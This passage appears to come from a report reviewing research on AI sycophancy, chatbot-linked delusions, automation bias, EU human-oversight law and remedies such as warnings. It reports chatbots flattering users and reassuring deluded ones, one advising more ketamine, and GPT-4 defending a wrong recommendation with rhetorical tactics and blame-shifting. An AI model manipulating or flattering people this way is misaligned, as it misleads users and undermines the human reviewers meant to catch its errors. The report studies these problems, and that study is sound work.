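Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues came closest to testing this on real people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about unwise things they had done or were considering in their personal lives, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

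The certainty of people with the sycophantic chatbot stayed flat or fell slightly from one session to the next, whereas it should have risen if approval builds on itself. It was also not significantly higher than that of people with the neutral chatbot, and intellectual humility was practically the same in both groups. But the study's design made a build-up of certainty unlikely. People picked from a list of 16 topics at each session, and the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations, so Mira could not have continued the story of her manager.

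In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than one with the neutral chatbot did. The criticism may therefore explain much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found between approval and criticism.

People's preferences about where to go for advice did change. With the neutral chatbot, they clearly preferred friends and family to the AI, but with the sycophantic one this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. These effects are small, but they could matter for belief, because friends and family are most likely to tell Mira that she has misjudged her manager. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other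 people try all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

People may also keep coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it either friendlier and more personal or colder and more formal. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. People did not find those versions more helpful, and four weeks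 of conversation brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

#### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known trial of long-term use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, but not what people believed.

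The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that voice chatbots led to slightly less loneliness and dependence than text chatbots. That analysis compared people with equal daily use, which is unreliable because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. A revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on the chatbot more at the end of the month. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship broke down in the second week could have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a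 result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not can separate the two explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 183 people were assigned to either talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. The link between heavy use and loneliness may therefore largely reflect who chooses to use chatbots heavily, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect or a serious effect on a few people.

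### People drawn into false beliefs

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it, and came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* analysed the transcript and found that he had asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and that it had reassured him each time. He gave up the belief after he described his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false.

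Brooks did check what the chatbot told him, but he kept asking the chatbot itself. Chandra and colleagues point out that he came to suspect it of flattery and kept using it anyway. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who had started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

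These accounts are detailed, but a single case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Psychotic episodes can begin in people with no previous illness, and people have long incorporated new technology into their delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, although that machine, unlike a chatbot, could not reply.

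Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the messages whose source they could identify came from conversations with GPT-4o. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and in all but one of the logs it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as conscious. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

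#### Who leads whom

If the chatbot only repeats what a deluded user says, its messages should not help to predict what the user says next. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on almost the same set of logs. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that uses all the earlier messages, giving more weight to recent ones, to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. It predicted users' messages much better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages.

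Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again, and raised the odds that the user would endorse one by about half. A chatbot that has endorsed a strange idea therefore tends to stick with it, which may do more than flattery to keep a delusion going.

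This is the best evidence so far that users and chatbots influence each other, but it is not proof. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something else could drive both sides of the conversation, and a worsening manic episode is an obvious candidate. The language model that marked each message was also given the three messages before it, so an outlandish reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would settle the question but would be unethical.

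### How common such cases are

Nobody knows how often chatbots lead people into delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases, and that lawsuits and news reports have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large set of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These counts leave out people who never contacted the group or never told a psychiatrist about their chatbot use, and may include people who would have become ill anyway.

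OpenAI has published the only estimate for a whole population of users. In October 2025 it said that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. But surveys suggest that roughly 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder in any given year, so a chatbot with no effect on anyone's mind would still receive many such messages. To find out how many of these people became ill because of a chatbot, researchers would need to know about their mental health before they started using it, which they can rarely learn from the conversations alone.

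## The argument that people are an unreliable safeguard against AI influence

Allan Brooks was the only person checking what ChatGPT told him, and for three weeks his checks failed. Ordinary uses of AI systems also rely on human judgement, which people exercise in three roles.

A user judges an answer for their own purposes, as when Mira asks a chatbot how long the drive to the ferry will take. She sees one answer at a time, and if it is wrong, she may miss the ferry. A professional checks a system as part of a job, as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside an AI system's suggestion, or a bank employee approves loans that software has recommended. Much of the harm from a mistake then falls on the patient or the applicant. An institution decides how much to rely on a system. A hospital can choose which scans the system reads, how many doctors look at its suggestions, and whether anyone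 compares the suggestions with later biopsies.

### The argument

The argument that human judgement is a weak safeguard has four premises.

1. People in these roles often judge claims that they cannot check.
2. They then lean on coherence, reassurance and responsiveness.
3. An AI system can show all three whether or not its claim is true.
4. Feedback that would expose a mistake comes late or never.

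The conclusion is that nobody should count on individual judgement alone to stop bad advice from an AI system.

The argument needs all four premises to hold in the same situation. If Mira can easily check a claim, she doesn't need cues. If an AI system sounded sure only when it was right, she could sensibly rely on its confidence. If she soon found out whenever it was wrong, she could learn how much to rely on it even if she couldn't check any single answer. The argument is therefore stronger in some settings than in others, depending on how often each premise is true there.

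### Claims that people could check but don't

Much of what AI systems produce is easy to check, which the first premise doesn't seem to account for. For example, people can run a program to see whether it crashes, or check whether a restaurant is at the address given.

But people catch only the errors they look for. Suppose Mira could check 80% of a chatbot's claims, bothers to check 30% of those, and spots nine errors out of ten when she does. The share of errors she catches is

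0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.22

If every claim were checkable, she would catch 27%. If she instead checked everything she could, she would catch 72%. The 30% checking rate is a guess, but it is close to the 28.7% of replies that users checked or challenged in Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people usually followed wrong advice on puzzles that take seconds to check. The first premise is therefore too narrow, because people often judge claims without checking them, whether or not they could.

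People use AI systems to save effort, and checking their output uses up the effort saved. A manager who asks for a summary of a 60-page report can check it fully only by reading the report. If a professional reviewer takes as long to check a recommendation as to work it out, the system saves the employer nothing, so the employer has a reason to allow less time than a proper check needs.

People do sometimes catch serious problems. In July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source software project refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

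### Automation bias among professionals

Professionals may not do better than ordinary users, even though they know the subject and have a duty to check. The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers documented this bias in aviation long before chatbots existed, and later in medicine.

In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed research on software that advises doctors. Where they could pool the results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

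In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
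| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, since the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. But even they gave the wrong classification more than half the time. The experiment compared right and wrong suggestions but didn't test the radiologists without any, so it can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made unaided.

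In a small 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The training evidently did not prevent the harm, although the trial can't show whether the training reduced it.

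Other experiments found that people defer no more to machines than to other people. In 2022 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported that 1,345 Dutch civil servants followed a prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because the Netherlands had just been through a scandal over one that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. The result also doesn't show that people reject wrong answers from machines, since someone who trusts machines and people equally can still accept a wrong answer from either.

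The evidence on professionals therefore supports the argument, though less firmly than the evidence on users does. The experiments are small or old, and tested weaker systems than professionals use now. Better systems make fewer mistakes, but reviewers then get less practice at finding them and have less reason to look.

### Whether discounting advice protects people

People's tendency to discount advice seems to count against the second premise. In experiments, they move on average only 39% of the way from their own initial estimate to an advisor's, so a convincing AI system might have less influence than its cues suggest.

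Discounting is a crude protection, because it weakens good advice along with bad. If Mira's first estimate is right and an AI system's is 100 km too high, moving 39% of the way towards it leaves her 39 km out. If the system is right and she is 100 km out, the same adjustment leaves her 61 km out. Many decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, also allow no middle course. And people may hardly discount advice if they see it before forming their own view, as in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz.

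Even experts can discount AI advice and still judge poorly. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported that radiologists in an experiment gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. The system was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same image.

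The second premise also groups together cues that differ in how much they change beliefs. The evidence is stronger for coherence and confidence than for comfort or feeling understood. The narrower premise that people rely on detailed, consistent and confident answers is enough for the argument. Language models produce such answers very easily.

### Whether accurate content does the persuading

One objection is that if AI systems persuade people mainly with facts, a system that is right should have more facts to use than one that is wrong. A 2025 project by Hackenburg and colleagues gives this objection some support. The Decoder reports that models in the project that packed their replies with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given only a basic instruction.

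But readers respond to claims that look factual, whether or not they are true. In the same project, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can use false claims when it has no more true ones, and people who need its help are unlikely to be able to tell which are false.

The newest conspiracy-theory research supports the same point with more recent models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood across several leading models whose instructions permitted lying, even with their usual safeguards in place.

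The same experiments also limit the third premise. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory, and telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly after arguments against a conspiracy theory but changed little after arguments for one. People who had become more inclined to believe a theory were apparently not much more inclined to spread it. The risk to other people may therefore be somewhat smaller than the changes in belief suggest.

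So the third premise is true of what AI systems can do, but how often they mislead people depends largely on their developers. An accuracy instruction protects Mira without her having to do anything. But she usually can't see whether her chatbot has one, so her judgement adds nothing to that protection.

### What happened when consultants challenged an AI system

People can also challenge an answer they doubt and see how the AI system responds. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and their colleagues studied professionals who did this, and Walsh summarises their findings in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

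The study followed 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, as they worked with GPT-4. Their task was to use financial data and interview notes to recommend one of a fictional company's clothing brands for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

Some consultants checked GPT-4's facts, some pointed out inconsistencies, and some argued for a different answer. GPT-4 generally defended its original recommendation, more intensely the harder they pushed. It first produced more statistics and other material to support its conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough and open, but kept the same conclusion. Finally it used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, further logical arguments and attempts to build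 rapport.

The researchers sorted these tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included laying out calculations in detail and apologising for an error while treating it as minor. One reply shifted the blame to the consultant with the words "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that favoured the original answer. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and describing the work as something "we" were doing together.

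These tactics combine coherence, reassurance and responsiveness in reply to the question meant to expose a mistake. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and Lifshitz told Walsh that it compromises the whole idea of keeping a human in the loop.

That conclusion is stronger than the study supports. The logs show what GPT-4 wrote, but the researchers did not randomly assign some consultants to a version that admitted its mistakes, so they can't tell how many people the rhetoric persuaded. An honest analyst would also use some of the same tactics, such as adding more figures to defend a correct recommendation.

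An earlier experiment with more than 750 BCG consultants gives better evidence of harm. It used a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, concluded that GPT-4's persuasiveness made it hard for people to notice when it didn't suit the task.

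Accounts of the later study give different sizes for it. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, mentions 244 consultants. Walsh describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, so they may be a subset of the 244.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the business problem had one correct answer. The first objection is important, but the second is weaker because more than four in five consultants working alone reached the answer that the researchers had marked as correct. This suggests that GPT-4 led people away from the answer they would otherwise have chosen, though it doesn't prove that answer was the only defensible one.

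#### Models that give way instead

Other models give way when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London on 15 models that had answered questions about climate change correctly. When the researchers disagreed with them, all 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven older models by repeating false statements up to 50 times in one conversation. Inc. Russia reports that ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with 3 of 100 false statements at first and with 18 by the fiftieth repetition, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in only 0.08% of its replies. When the researchers argued for the statements instead of just repeating them, ChatGPT 3.5 agreed less often overall, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1% to 22%. (Some of DeepSeek's replies were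 sarcastic, so the last figure may be too high.)

As with agreement, a model's refusal to change its answer when challenged is evidence that the answer is right only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Mira would need to know how often her model does each before she could learn much from its reaction.

### Late and missing feedback

The fourth premise depends more on the job than the others do. A programmer may learn within a minute that suggested code doesn't work. A bank employee may wait years to learn that a borrower can't repay, and will never learn whether an applicant the bank turned down would have repaid. Employers face the same problem with the people they didn't hire. If an AI system wrongly rejects good applicants, the records will show only that most of the people it accepted did well.

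Even with prompt feedback, an individual learns slowly how reliable a system is. Suppose a professional learns the outcome of 20 cases. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of making no mistakes in those cases (0.9²⁰), and a system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). Seeing no mistakes in 20 cases is therefore only weak evidence that a system has the lower error rate.

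An institution can do much better. If a hospital follows up 1,000 cases, it should find about 50 mistakes from the better system and about 100 from the worse one. Chance will usually move those totals by no more than about 14 and 19 respectively, so the hospital can tell which system it has. It can do this by counting outcomes, without judging how convincing any explanation is. The four-premise argument therefore applies much less to institutions than to individuals.

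Institutions often don't use this advantage. Randazzo told Walsh about a conversation with pharmaceutical executives who saw little to worry about because they already had people in the loop. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In 2022 he argued that such policies create a false sense of security because people often can't provide the oversight they require.

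An AI system's suggestions may go unchecked because each person or institution relies on another to check them. A patient may assume that the doctor has checked a suggestion, the doctor may assume that the hospital tested the system before buying it, and the hospital may have bought it on the understanding that a doctor would check every suggestion.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over to real life

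Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems can change people's minds in experiments, but he argues that this is the easy part. A persuader must first get someone's attention, which is difficult, and changing a view that someone already holds is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit the influence of AI systems, good or bad, for the foreseeable future.

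The costs of political campaigning support Simon's argument. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Those figures include the cost of reaching people. A model can write a message for almost nothing, so the saving would be far larger if writing were the main expense.

The objection applies most strongly to persuaders nobody asked to hear from. Mira opens a chatbot because she wants an answer, and a professional reviewer reads an AI system's output because it is part of the job, so the system already has their attention. Simon's second difficulty also matters less here, because people who ask for advice often have no firm view to defend. An effect also doesn't have to last to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the change in opinion had disappeared within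 months, but a bad recommendation can cause harm even if a loan officer believes it only until the loan goes through.

Real life offers protections that experiments remove. Mira can ask a friend, search the web or wait until tomorrow. But nobody is testing her, and she may be tired or in a hurry. So Simon gives good reasons to doubt that AI systems will soon reshape elections, but weaker reasons to expect people to catch bad advice they asked for.

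### What EU law expects of human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act relies on the second role, the professional who checks a system. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some systems for hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component of certain products. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk.

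Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that develops such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

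Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that the Act's provision on automation bias is, to their knowledge, the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names. During the drafting, the European Parliament warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement and that human review would not work in every case, but the final text doesn't repeat that explanation.

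Laux and Ruschemeier see several weaknesses in the provision. It requires companies to make awareness of automation bias possible but not to reduce the bias, and awareness often isn't enough. (Allan Brooks suspected ChatGPT of flattery and carried on.) The duty also falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The reviewer's motivation and the way the deployer organises the work contribute to the bias, as does the system's design. Article 26 requires deployers to assign people with the necessary skills, but it doesn't give them the specific duty concerning automation bias. Proving that bias occurred is also hard, because it requires establishing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is impossible for many decisions, such as who should have got a job.

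Article 14 gives little protection to people in the first role. The Act does not count someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes as a deployer, and most questions people ask a chatbot at home do not involve a high-risk system.

The article's requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Commission says the delay should allow time to finish technical standards and other support. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would make the duty to enable awareness of this bias less vague.

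In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says too many people perceive human oversight "as a panacea".

### How much a second reviewer adds

Even a poor reviewer stops some mistakes, so the argument's conclusion is about how much protection people provide. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the participants who did best, with payment and immediate feedback, rejected 42% of wrong advice. If professional reviewers did no better, that might be enough protection for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

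Adding a second reviewer helps less if the same cues mislead both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer catches 42% of bad advice and misses 58%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.58 × 0.58 = 34% of it, so together they catch 66%. If the same cues lead the second reviewer to accept all the bad advice that the first accepted, together they still catch only 42%.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Some bad advice may be convincing enough to fool anyone, while the rest has flaws that an attentive reader will usually notice. The third column of the table shows the case where half of the bad advice fools everybody and each reviewer independently catches 84% of the other half, so each reviewer again catches 42% of the total.

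| Reviewers | Errors independent | Half of the bad advice fools everyone | Same cues mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 66% | 49% | 42% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 93% | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99% | 50% | 42% |

Adding enough reviewers will catch almost every mistake if their errors are independent, but it soon stops helping much if they tend to miss the same ones. An institution can't tell which is true by measuring only how well each reviewer does alone. It would have to measure how often its reviewers miss the same mistakes.

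Extra reviewers also reject more good advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each reviewer rejects 10% of the good ones. A single reviewer lets 29 bad recommendations through and blocks 95 good ones. Two independent reviewers, either of whom can block a recommendation, let about 17 bad ones through but block about 180 good ones. Whether a second reviewer is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an institution is better placed to decide that than either reviewer.

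Article 14 already requires two reviewers in one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks stop one reviewer from persuading the other, but both may still look at the same blurred photograph and the same match on screen. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second reviewer for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

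## What helps people judge AI advice better

Telling people to be more sceptical of AI can leave them worse off. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of Mira's questions correctly, and she would get 50% right on her own. If she accepts everything, she is right 90% of the time. If she rejects 30% of its answers at random and works those out for herself, her accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

so her caution has cost her 12 percentage points.

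Mira benefits only from discernment, which means rejecting wrong answers more readily than right ones. If she rejected every wrong answer and no right ones, she would keep the 90 right answers in every 100 and get half of the other ten right herself, scoring 95%. If her discernment is imperfect, she gains only if she is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, because the chatbot gives nine right answers for every wrong one. The table shows how this changes with the chatbot's accuracy when Mira's stays at 50%.

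| Chatbot's accuracy | Mira accepts everything | Mira rejects 30% at random | Mira has perfect discernment | How many times likelier she must be to reject a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | more than 1 |
| 70% | 70% | 64% | 85% | more than 2.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 95% | more than 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 84% | 99.5% | more than 99 |

The more accurate a chatbot is, the fewer mistakes a remedy can help people catch, and the more correct answers people reject by distrusting it generally. Mira's task is even harder if she also struggles with the questions the chatbot gets wrong. But some mistakes matter much more than others, and a patient might sensibly give up several right answers to avoid one dangerous mistake.

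Researchers often make the AI wrong at least half the time to see what people do with bad advice. General distrust then does little or no damage to participants' accuracy, so a remedy can look successful even if it would harm people who use a good assistant.

### A button for checking health claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it sounds conversational, and whether giving them a way to check its claims helps. They told 477 people that they would be trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

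The researchers also varied the help people had with checking answers. One group had none, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could not go on until they clicked a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth could choose whether to click it.

People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that a chatty style suppresses the belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they attributed the effect to a feeling of social presence, so the effect is better supported than either explanation.

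McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a warning icon was not enough to lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which nearly half did when clicking was optional.

The button gives chatbot users feedback they normally lack, and it takes one click. But people who choose to click may already have had doubts, so the feedback may not explain all of their drop in trust. The required button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have kept trust high for true answers. Participants also rated only one answer, and people may stop clicking after a month of answers that turn out to be right.

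In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI-generated search answers about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. People were more likely to say they would verify an answer if they already doubted it. Neither a disclaimer advising them to verify the answer nor cited sources made them more likely to say they would, and highly credible sources made them less likely. When checking is optional, people will therefore tend to miss the most convincing mistakes. The experiment recorded only what people said they would check, and they probably check less in practice because it takes effort.

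### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to protect people from AI influence by teaching them how developers train language models. They built a game called LLMimic, in which players act as a model in training. Players first predict the next words of a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose the better of two acceptable replies. The game tracks their mistakes and rewards as a developer would track a model's. It also shows how models persuade people, for example by using emotional appeals and personal details.

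The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults either to play the game, which took about 15 minutes, or to watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then dealt with one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, and another tried to get money by any means, with no charitable cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and promoted some hotels as "Featured". No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it would.

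Playing the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. That would lower a 50% chance of being persuaded to 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two thirds.

Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation, which the researchers classed as ethical. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build general resistance that doesn't distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. But players may have become somewhat more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 against $62) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61). However, each group had only a few dozen people, and the money was imaginary.

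It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards, but this didn't explain why they resisted persuasion better. Trust in AI fell about as much after the game as after the video. The part about persuasion may have helped more than the part about training, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants met the persuader in the same session, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts. Few people would spend 15 minutes on such a game unless someone paid or required them to.

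Puppart and Aru (2025) had high-school students solve mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a short text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Across the experiment, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this share, and it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions. A general lesson can teach people that some answers will be wrong, but it doesn't help them much to identify which ones.

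### Labels and warnings

A label saying that a message comes from an AI system does little, as earlier sections described. A label that reveals a motive may do no better. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four shoppers noticed the promotion, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly weaken its effect.

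General disclaimers have a mixed record. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two difficult tasks, answering logic questions from an American law-school admission test and counting the beans in photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice.

Of the three remedies tested, only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. In general, the remedies reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. Participants also tended to become more confident after choosing wrongly.

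A disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it gives people no more reason to doubt a wrong answer than a right one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues instead built a program that reads each chatbot reply as it appears and warns the user, through an animated dog, when it detects manipulation. The program looks for five tactics, including flattery, favouring a brand and slipping in changes the user didn't ask for. A separate model checks the replies, so the chatbot doesn't have to check its own.

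They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics. One group had no help. Two groups read about the tactics in advance, and two got warnings when the program detected one. In each pair, one group also had to write a response.

| Group | Followed the manipulated recommendations |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warnings during the conversation | 53.7% |
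| Warnings during the conversation, with a written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warnings significantly reduced compliance; learning about the tactics in advance did not. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments on misinformation, in which similar lessons helped people tell reliable information from unreliable without making them distrust everything. Most of that research used static material such as social media posts, where people don't have to spot the tactic in the middle of a helpful conversation.

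Participants could also flag replies they thought were manipulative, but 80% never did. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies, and followed the recommendations that came with flattery 77% of the time. The plain warnings changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation, so any protection would probably end when someone switched the program off.

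The 18-point drop is large, but each group had only about 30 people. The drop was measured only for recommendations that contained a manipulative tactic, so it's unclear whether the warnings also put people off sound ones. Warning programs make mistakes, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a mistaken monitor can steer users away from accurate information. People also get used to warnings they see repeatedly. The researchers gave participants the program, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would install it themselves.

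### Answering before seeing the advice

People who write down their own answer first have something to compare with the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but people disliked the designs that helped them most.

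Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they force people to stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

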